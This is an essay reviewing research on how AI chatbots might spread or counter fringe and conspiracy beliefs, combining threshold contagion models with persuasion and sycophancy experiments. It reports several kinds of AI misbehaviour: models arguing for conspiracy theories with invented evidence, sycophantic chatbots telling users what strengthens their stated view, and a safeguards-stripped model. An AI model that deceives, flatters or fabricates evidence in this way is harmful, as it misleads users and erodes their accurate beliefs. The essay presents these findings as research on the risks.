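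Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, analysed a population in which people meet at random and remember recent exposures. They showed that a contagion behaves like a disease, able to take off from a handful of cases, if the chance of adopting after one exposure is at least half the chance after two. Otherwise, under some conditions, it dies out when it starts with a small group of adopters but takes over the population when it starts with a slightly larger one. In the example, the chance after one exposure is 10%, well below half the 37% chance after two. The base rate would have to reach about 23% to meet that condition. Their model differs from Wan and colleagues' in several ways, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests that an AI could make single contacts five times as effective and the belief would still need a critical mass to spread.

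The effect of a higher base rate also depends on the network. Suppose everyone has twelve contacts and two people start as believers. On a random network, where the two have no contacts in common, they convert 0.48 people in the first step without the AI and 2.4 with it. On a clustered ring, where the two are neighbours and share ten contacts, they convert 3.2 without it and 3.9 with it. A higher base rate therefore helps a belief most when its holders are scattered among people who have never met another believer. On the clustered ring, raising the reinforced rate from 0.30 to 0.40 would produce more conversions (4.2), but it would not help the scattered believers at this stage.

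The example may overstate the AI's effect. It starts with a reinforced rate fifteen times the base rate, but none of the adoption studies that Eckles and colleagues collected found that an additional adopting contact beyond the first multiplied the rate by five or more. Those studies did not measure fringe beliefs, for which a lone believer may be unusually unconvincing. But if the true ratio is closer to two, single contacts already work fairly well and an AI has less to change. The example also holds $p_2$ fixed, although a chatbot that strengthens one friend's case would presumably strengthen two friends' case as well.

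### Lowering everyone's threshold by one point

Wan and colleagues mostly gave everyone the same settings. Granovetter's model lets thresholds vary from person to person, and in that model the same small push can have almost no effect or change the outcome greatly.

Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and that everyone can see what share of the population has adopted. The share whose threshold is $r$ or lower is

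$$F(r) = \Phi\left(\frac{r-m}{12}\right),$$

where $m$ is the mean threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Start with no adopters. In the first round, only the small group whose thresholds are zero or lower adopts, and adoption then builds round by round until $r = F(r)$.

| Round | Adoption if the mean threshold is 25% | Adoption if it is 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
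| 2 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 19.3% |
| 14 | 4.0% | 81.7% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 100.0% |

With a mean threshold of 25%, each round adds fewer people than the last and adoption settles at 4%. With a mean of 24%, the additions shrink for the first few rounds and then grow. In the first population, only 6.1% of people have thresholds of 6.4% or lower, so adoption can't reach 6.4% on its own. Lowering every threshold by one point closes this gap, though 0.35 of a point would have been enough.

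Lowering the mean threshold from 40% to 39% raises adoption from about 430 people in a million to about 590. Hardly anyone has a threshold near zero, so the early adopters meet almost nobody else's threshold. The same AI, with the same effect on each person, therefore has no noticeable effect on adoption here. But it does have a hidden effect, because the share of believers needed to tip the population falls from about 36% to 34%.

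The population with a mean of 25% also has such a tipping point, at 8.6%. If some event pushed adoption past it, the belief would spread to nearly everyone with no change in thresholds. *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* (Granovetter and Soong, 1986) describes a business use for this. A firm could cut its price briefly, push sales past the tipping point, then restore the old price and keep the customers. A temporary AI campaign could work the same way. In the example, an AI that lowered the mean to 24% for nine rounds would bring adoption to 9.2%, and the belief would keep spreading after the AI had gone and the mean had returned to 25%. Eight rounds would bring adoption to only 8.0%, which is too low for the belief to keep spreading.

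### Why the jump is so sharp

The jump depends on assumptions that real societies do not meet, including full mixing, in which everyone responds to the same overall share of participants. Granovetter relaxed this assumption by giving extra weight to friends in his crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99. The most common result in most of his simulations was one rioter, compared with 100 in the original model. He also imagined random crowds of 100 drawn from a city with the same spread of thresholds. Just over half of them would produce one rioter or none. A society consists of many such groups, so lowering the mean threshold by a point would probably tip some of them and leave others unchanged, and the national total would rise gradually.

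The model also fixes each person's threshold and assumes people follow it exactly. If some people adopt by mistake, the population with the higher mean may also tip, as happened in Macy and Evtushenko's model when people made occasional errors. In the example, about 0.4% of the population adopting by mistake would be enough. The jump would still exist, but at a higher mean threshold, so lowering the mean from 25% to 24% would make no difference. Other models have no thresholds. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people average the opinions around them, and in its simplest version, doubling the AI's bias doubles the final shift in opinion.

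The example also assumes that nobody opposes the belief. If one person in eight would never adopt it, and the rest had a mean threshold of 24%, adoption would stall at about 5%. But refusers alone only move the tipping point, because lowering the mean to 23.8% would still set off the cascade. Opposition that grows as the belief spreads would limit it more. Granovetter and Soong considered buyers who drop a product once too many others have it, and found that demand could then fluctuate without settling. Similarly, some people may enjoy a conspiracy theory less once all their neighbours believe it, and fact-checkers have more reason to respond to a claim that is spreading.

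Finally, the example assumes a bell curve for convenience. In *Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016), the thresholds observed for an online service were lognormal, meaning bunched at low values with a long tail of high ones. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) reports large groups at the extremes: people who would adopt whatever others did and people who never would. A small shift in everyone else's thresholds does not change what either group would do. The example shows that a tiny average effect can have an enormous result, but it gives no reason to expect such a result for a particular belief.

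### A lower threshold or an extra persuader

An AI would tip the population with a mean threshold of 25% if it lowered everybody's threshold by one percentage point, or if it permanently convinced 0.4% of people, whatever their friends thought. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from the final level of adoption which of the two had happened. They could find out by comparing people who have different numbers of believing friends.

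The table below gives the percentage of people who adopt in the first example ($i = 2$, $p_1 = 0.02$, $p_2 = 0.30$).

| | No believing friends | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 2 | 31 | 52 |
| AI persuades 10% of people by itself | 10 | 12 | 38 | 57 |
| AI raises $p_1$ to 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 37 | 56 |
| AI counts as one more believer | 2 | 31 | 52 | 66 |

An AI that persuades people by itself and one that strengthens a friend's case give almost the same results except among people with no believing friends, whom the first AI converts and the second does not. If the AI instead acts as an additional believing friend, each person becomes as likely to adopt the belief as someone with one more believing friend, and the largest gain is among people with exactly one. An experiment that measures only a chatbot's average effect, without asking how many of the participants' friends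 hold the belief, cannot distinguish these cases.

Lazzaro and colleagues offer a way to measure such rows. They asked 399 people whether they would buy into a lottery if zero, one, two, three or four of their four peers had done so, and paid them according to their answers. When participants could see that 90% of the balls in an urn were winners, those willing to play needed 0.3 adopting peers on average. This rose to 1.6 when the experimenters hid the colour of half the balls. People relied more on their peers when they were less certain, so an AI that made a fringe claim seem more certain might lower thresholds without claiming to be anyone's friend. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some people to talk with an AI that promotes the claim, then ask everyone how likely they would be to accept it if none, one or more of their friends did. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven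 Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, have measured curves of this kind in AI agents, but not in people. People's answers about their beliefs would be weaker evidence than Lazzaro and colleagues had, because there would be no lottery to pay out and people may not know how they would react to their friends.

Estimates from records of real adoptions overstate thresholds when they use the usual method, which treats the number of a person's contacts who had adopted by the time the person did as the threshold. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) shows why. Suppose three people all know one another, one adopts unprompted, and each of the others needs one adopting friend. Whoever adopts last will have two adopting friends and will seem to have needed both. The count is exact only if the person declined when one fewer friend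 had adopted. In simulated networks with about 20 contacts per person, that was true of 13 out of 983 adopters.

The size of the error depends on how often people reconsider. Someone who thinks about the moon landings once a year may find that three friends have come to believe they were faked since the last time, while someone who discusses them with a chatbot every week will notice when the first friend does. Even if one friend is enough to persuade either of them, researchers will record a threshold of three for the first person and one for the second. A chatbot that only kept a question on people's minds would therefore seem to have lowered their thresholds. To rule this out, researchers would need to know when people considered the belief and rejected it, as well as when they accepted it.

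## How far can one conversation with an AI move a fringe belief?

An AI has to change what someone thinks is true, whether it strengthens a friend's case, stands in for a friend or recruits believers by itself. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this for conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they half believed it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers admitted only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75.

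Each participant then had a text conversation with an AI and rated the theory again. The researchers randomly instructed the AI either to argue against the theory or to argue for it, which they call "bunking". An automated check against web sources rated 91% of the theories false, though a few, such as those about Kennedy's assassination, have too many believers to count as fringe.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

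In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained not to refuse requests, which removed almost all its safeguards. The AI was instructed to argue as a confident expert and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief started at an average of 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the belief and fell by 12.1 when the AI debunked it, but the difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The typical conversation lasted about five minutes, in which the AI wrote about 820 words and the participant about 120.

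There was no group that talked about something unrelated. The team relied on earlier experiments, in which such conversations hardly changed belief at all.

Debunking moved 16% of people at least 40 points in the AI's direction, while promotion moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely, but the scale probably accounts for part of the gap. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. If the starting ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants started too high to rise 40 points, and a tenth started too low to fall 40. Among people who had room to move that far, the shares would be nearer 18% for debunking and 10% for promotion.

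For ethical reasons, everyone in the promoting group then read that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the promoting conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

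So the new beliefs were easy to reverse. But when the AI argued against the belief from the outset, people ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about twice as far below as those who were persuaded and then corrected, so some of the promotion's effect may have survived the correction. The correction also came within minutes, along with an admission that the AI had been misleading, and someone persuaded by a chatbot at home might never get either.

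### Holding the AI to true claims

The second experiment repeated the first with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to the public. Its safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the promoting conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the same model, which had previously been allowed to invent evidence, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because, in about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with 64% of the unrestricted model's effect.

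That remaining effect shows that an AI can promote a false theory mostly with true statements. NASA probably erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, for example, and a chatbot can say so without mentioning that recordings of the broadcast survive. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find nothing to correct.

The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time. It left their normal safeguards in place and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them readily promoted conspiracy theories.

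| Model | Change after promoting | Change after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among participants in that group. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists being used this way, but anyone running a campaign could choose one of the other three.

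The newer models moved people further than GPT-4o did. That may reflect greater skill, but the conversations were also nearly twice as long, and the participants were over ten years younger on average, than in the first two experiments. More frequent false claims do not seem to explain the difference. Gemini raised belief less than Claude did, even though the claims it made when promoting a belief were false twice as often, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

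### Who moved most

People varied widely around the averages. Costello and colleagues estimated how much the same person's belief would differ after a conversation promoting it compared with one debunking it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter.

Attitudes towards AI best predicted how far people moved. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. More educated people were slightly harder to move. Political views, religiosity, race and age showed no reliable connection. The gap also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base that features in many stories about aliens.

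In Watts's model, whether a cascade can start depends on how the most easily tipped people are connected, so the quarter of participants who could be moved may matter more than the average participant. If people who trust AI tend to know one another, AI promotion of a fringe belief could succeed among them while having little effect elsewhere. The participants in these experiments didn't know each other, so the experiments can't show whether this happens.

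It is unclear whether people prefer an AI that promotes a theory or one that debunks it. In the first two experiments, participants preferred the promoting AI. They found its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial, and they said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment). But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the combined ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking. The newer models may explain the reversal. The paper's discussion relies on the earlier result and does not reconcile the two, although people's preference bears on which kind of AI they would return to.

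### Talking believers out of a theory

The method grew out of research that aimed to reduce conspiracy beliefs rather than promote them. Many psychologists had argued that these beliefs satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and that evidence would therefore do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never heard good answers to their specific reasons for believing. They had GPT-4 Turbo read each believer's evidence and argue against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes.

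In two experiments with 2,190 believers, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more among people who discussed their theory with the AI than among those who discussed something else with it. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the others. Belief fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, though by only about six points.

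In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones reduced belief. Their standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. The reduction did not detectably change when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its answers. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for victims, and the reduction shrank to 3.8 points.

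The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so warmth or apparent neutrality may still help a little. In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual believer had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

Before the conversation, believers in that experiment also reported how many of the people close to them had said they agreed with the theory, a measure directly relevant to thresholds. Among the quarter with the most agreement, debunking lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, compared with 13.1 points for all participants. The trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. Agreement among friends evidently doesn't make people immune to an AI's arguments, but it could still make those arguments considerably less effective. Since everyone in the experiment already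 believed the theory, the result can't show whether someone with one believing friend is easier to convert than someone with none.

Arguments also reduced belief more than disapproval did. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such theories. A debunking conversation with an AI lowered belief by 9.3 points more than just telling participants that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, and by 13.1 points more than an unrelated conversation.

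A cascade is easiest to stop early, but that is also when there is the least evidence to argue with. Harm can come early too. In 2020, claims that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks, as Uko (2026) recalls in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

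In both cases, conversations about the theory lowered belief by about seven points more than unrelated conversations did, roughly half the effect for older theories. They also lowered belief by about six points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. After the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI used fewer facts and more often urged people to wait for evidence or asked what would change their minds. This suggests that other approaches can also work, though facts seem to work best.

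In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. The experiments tested only debunking, so they don't show how well an AI could promote a theory in the first days after an event, when reliable rebuttals are scarce.

### Why AI persuades

Research on ordinary politics also suggests that supplying information makes AI more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how far 19 models could move the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and randomly varied the models' strategy. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction,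 as did models told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens sympathetically before making a case.

Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Larger models were more persuasive, but later training, after the initial training on text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain the researchers would expect from building a model with 100 times the computing power.

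Producing more claims also made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

For conspiracy theories, accuracy seems to matter more. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut the effect of its promotion by about a third even when the model complied, although the average number of checkable claims on the topic hardly changed between the two experiments (12.6 and 12.0 per conversation). A likely reason is that the best evidence for a false conspiracy theory, unlike the evidence for a sound policy, has to be invented.

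*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who had good reasons to try hard. British participants discussed one of ten policy questions by text with a human or AI persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

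| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The coaching made debaters at most slightly more persuasive, though it let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity.

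The AI's advantage in changing opinions came from how much it could write. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. They imposed both limits at once, so it isn't clear whether speed matters in itself or only because it leaves time for more claims.

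*Just the Facts* does not necessarily contradict this, although it found no detectable loss of persuasion when the AI's answers were cut to half their length. Those shorter answers still contained two-thirds as many claims, whereas the limits on speed and length left only one-third. In the contest, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the same pattern held in *Just the Facts*, the shorter answers would have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, which an experiment of that size could have missed.

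A friend who doubts the moon landings has the same disadvantage as the debaters and is less prepared. An AI could supply the facts and objections that the friend can't, which is the most plausible way for it to raise the base rate. But the debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they wrote to. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust.

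### How long the change lasts

The effects of debunking have lasted well in some experiments. In the 2024 study, belief was no higher two months after the conversation than immediately afterwards. Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the immediate reduction in antisemitic beliefs remained after a month, but much of the apparent loss arose because belief in the comparison group had also declined by then. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82 to 67 and had risen only to 70 a month later.

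Effects on political opinions faded faster. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with debaters, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

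None of this shows how long belief in a promoted conspiracy theory would last, because the researchers corrected everyone straight away. Most people who stop believing the moon landings were staged will find support in the news, their schoolbooks and their friends' views, while new believers will meet contradiction. A new belief could therefore fade faster than a debunked one returns, unless the believer seeks out others who share it. If it fades within weeks, the believer has little time to persuade anyone else.

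### From thirteen points to an adoption

A contagion model counts people who have adopted a belief, while these experiments measure movement along a scale. The average participant in the first promotion experiment moved 13.6 points, enough to take someone from 55 to about 69, which is still closer to "uncertain" than to "definitely true". If everyone moved that far, there might be hardly any new believers. The same average could arise if a third of participants jumped by 40 points, nearly to certainty, and nobody else moved, which would create many new believers. Only 7% moved at least 40 points, which suggests that the actual shift was closer to uniform.

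Expressing the change in standard deviations can make it look bigger than it is. The researchers included only people who started in the middle of the scale, so starting ratings varied little. As a result, a modest change of 13.6 points came to 1.19 standard deviations, which is enormous by the usual standards of persuasion research. In *Just the Facts*, where ratings varied more, a change of 10.9 points came to 0.54 standard deviations.

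People whose beliefs change may not spread their new beliefs to others. After the AI promoted the theory in the fourth experiment, participants became only slightly more willing, if at all, to share posts supporting it.

The experiments asked all participants to pick a theory they were unsure about. This was a good way to compare promotion with debunking, because both groups had room to move. But most people reject fringe beliefs, and the experiments did not test whether an AI could make them less sure of that rejection. In the contest with debaters, which covered policy questions, 48% of those who had disagreed with a position supported it after talking to the AI. However, people may be much less willing to consider a claim about the moon landings that they find absurd than an argument for a tax or benefit they oppose.

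People who are unsure about a theory may also be more likely to know someone who believes it. If some of them became unsure because a friend believes the theory, the AI was adding to that friend's influence and would have less effect on people who know no believers. The promotion experiments did not compare people with different numbers of believing friends, so they can't show whether this is true.

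Participants were also in a paid study, talking to a chatbot that kept to a single topic. Persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use can be far weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that it moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

Small numbers of converts could still matter. Suppose that 5% of a population is unsure about a theory and nearly everyone else rejects it. If one conversation each convinced a tenth of the unsure people and changed no one else's mind, belief would rise by half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice in most populations. But in the earlier example, where the average threshold was 25%, permanently convincing 0.4% of people was enough to start a cascade that reached nearly everyone. The converts would have to stay convinced, though, and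 other people would have to find out what they believed.

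## Do personalisation and repeated conversations add to the effect?

Unlike the chatbots in most persuasion experiments, a friend who doubts the moon landings knows which arguments appeal to the person they are talking to, and can bring the subject up again next week. But chatbots can now remember what their users told them months ago, and they are available at any hour. If personalisation and repetition add enough to the effect of one conversation, a single chatbot might influence someone as much as several believing friends would.

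### Tailoring arguments to a person's background

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents, human or AI, were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

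When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked those details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the details than without them.

It is unclear whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although these figures seem to show that it did and the article originally said so. That claim depends on comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data, and the researchers had miscalculated the comparison. According to Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), the odds were 49% higher with personal data, but the margin of error ran from 3% lower to 128% higher. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and with a very large one.

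Hackenburg and colleagues, in their *Science* study of British political opinions, found a small benefit from personalisation. They tried three methods. One put information about the participant in the AI's instructions, and the other two used such information in training. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

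The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Salvi's team ran only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, too few to detect a gain as small as Hackenburg's. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Personalisation may help more when an AI has room for only a couple of points, because it helps the AI choose the ones that suit its listener. An AI that can write hundreds of words can include them all. Since the amount of information seems to be the main reason AI persuades, the longer format also leaves less for personalisation to add.

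The researchers also assigned the debaters sides at random. In most conditions, debaters moved slightly towards their assigned side, as people often do when they argue for something. Only those who debated GPT-4 with personal data did not. Part of its apparent advantage may therefore come from preventing people from persuading themselves, which would matter less in an ordinary conversation.

Tailoring has also failed to help in single messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader did not make them more persuasive, however many of the reader's attributes GPT-4 used. One explanation is that the best case for a policy is much the same for everyone.

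### Answering a person's own reasons

An AI that addresses a person's specific reasons for a belief is adapting to them in a way that demographic data do not allow. One person who doubts the moon landings may be puzzled by a flag that seems to wave, and another by how the astronauts survived the radiation. Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old graduate reveals little about which of these puzzles them.

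Any chatbot can adapt to its user to some extent, because it reads what the user writes. Even without personalisation, the AI in Hackenburg's study could respond to objections as they came up. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of that gain presumably came from answering objections, though a conversation can also include more facts.

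One of Hackenburg's methods of personalisation gave the AI the participant's written reasons before the conversation began. This too added less than a point. But participants in the comparison group could mention their reasons during the conversation, so the result shows only that giving the AI those reasons in advance adds little. Answering them may still make the AI more persuasive.

Personalisation could help more with conspiracy theories, where people's reasons for belief vary widely. Costello and colleagues built their debunking conversations around each believer's own evidence, and such conversations later worked better than a list of checked facts. But a list also differs from a conversation in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering someone's own reasons.

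All of these experiments gave the AI at most a short form and about a paragraph of reasons. A chatbot whose user has told it their worries for a year has much more information about them, so the small effect of a short profile may not be a good guide to how persuasive such a chatbot could be.

### How flattery can build certainty

A chatbot can also strengthen a belief it isn't trying to promote, simply by agreeing with its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye et al., 2025) found, in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them.

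It is tempting to blame this on vanity or careless thinking. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed that neither is necessary. The user in their simulations is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes her mind by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about where it came from. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the moon landings were real or staged. Each round of conversation has four steps:

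1. She states one of the two views, choosing between them in proportion to her belief. At 50% she is equally likely to state either, and if her belief in staging reaches 90%, she says "staged" nine times out of ten.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her about one piece. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic, and reports whatever would most strengthen the view she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
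4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and reports honestly.

A report of evidence for staging is 60% likely if the landings were staged and 40% likely if they were real, so each such report multiplies her odds by 1.5. One report takes her from 50% to 60%, and a second takes her to 69%. After twelve more reports for staging than against it, she is over 99% sure the landings were staged.

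Her only mistake is the assumption in step 4. The chatbot's reply partly reflects what she has just said, so she is counting her own opinion as new evidence. The more she believes in staging, the more often she says so, and the more support she receives.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. An honest chatbot almost never led the user to become 99% confident of the false view. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic 10% of the time did so significantly more often, and one that was always sycophantic led the user to that level of confidence in half of the conversations. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, misled the user less often than a sycophantic one did.

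The figure of one half applies to someone who starts out undecided, and few people are undecided about a fringe belief. The same rules give very different results for sceptics:

| Initial belief in the false view | Chance that an always-sycophantic chatbot makes the user 99% sure of it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 23% | 3% |
| 12% | 0.06% |

Someone who starts at 12% will usually say that the landings were real, and the chatbot will agree. In this model, sycophancy alone would strengthen most people's rejection of a fringe belief. But if a few believing friends had already raised that person to 50%, the chatbot would have an even chance of making the person certain that the landings were faked. The chatbot can't replace those first friends in this model, but it can reduce how many more are needed.

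Real sceptics may be more exposed than the table suggests. A person who asks a chatbot for evidence that the moon landings were staged may get it, whether or not they believe the claim. The model cannot represent such requests.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps, but does not solve the problem, because the chatbot can still choose which of its two true pieces of evidence to mention. If the user says the landings were staged, an always-sycophantic chatbot will have a supporting fact to offer 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$), compared with 40% for an honest one. If she says they were real, she will hear evidence of staging only 16% of the time. With belief $p$ in staging, the next fact favours staging with probability

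$$0.64p + 0.16(1-p),$$

which exceeds one half once $p$ passes about 71%. Below that level, true facts tend to bring her back to the truth, and above it, they tend to carry her further away.

Warning the user also helps. When she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was, she became certain of the false view much less often. She quickly recognised a chatbot that was sycophantic nearly all the time, but one that was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time still misled her more often than an honest one. Selected true facts misled a warned user more than invented ones did, probably because the selection is harder to notice.

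Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a similar effect in an experiment with people, who aren't ideal Bayesians. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 offered another sequence that fitted the rule.

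| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8% | +10 |
| No special instructions | 6% | +5 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14% | −21 |
| At random | 30% | −57 |

An ordinary chatbot thus had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It raised their confidence only slightly. Most of its effect came from not showing people the evidence that would have proved them wrong. A friend who shares their belief may do the same, but other friends are usually around to object.

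### Weeks of conversation

If certainty builds up as it does in the simulations, studies that follow people for several weeks should detect it. Two such studies did not, although neither was a close test.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers with it every other day for three weeks. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than users of the neutral one. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants chose from 16 topics, so few of them can have spent three weeks building up a single belief.

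In the other study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with the same chatbot once a week for four weeks. People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Many nevertheless said that the conversations had changed their views considerably, so feeling influenced is evidently a poor measure of how much someone's views have changed. People who trusted AI more were more likely to report such a change.

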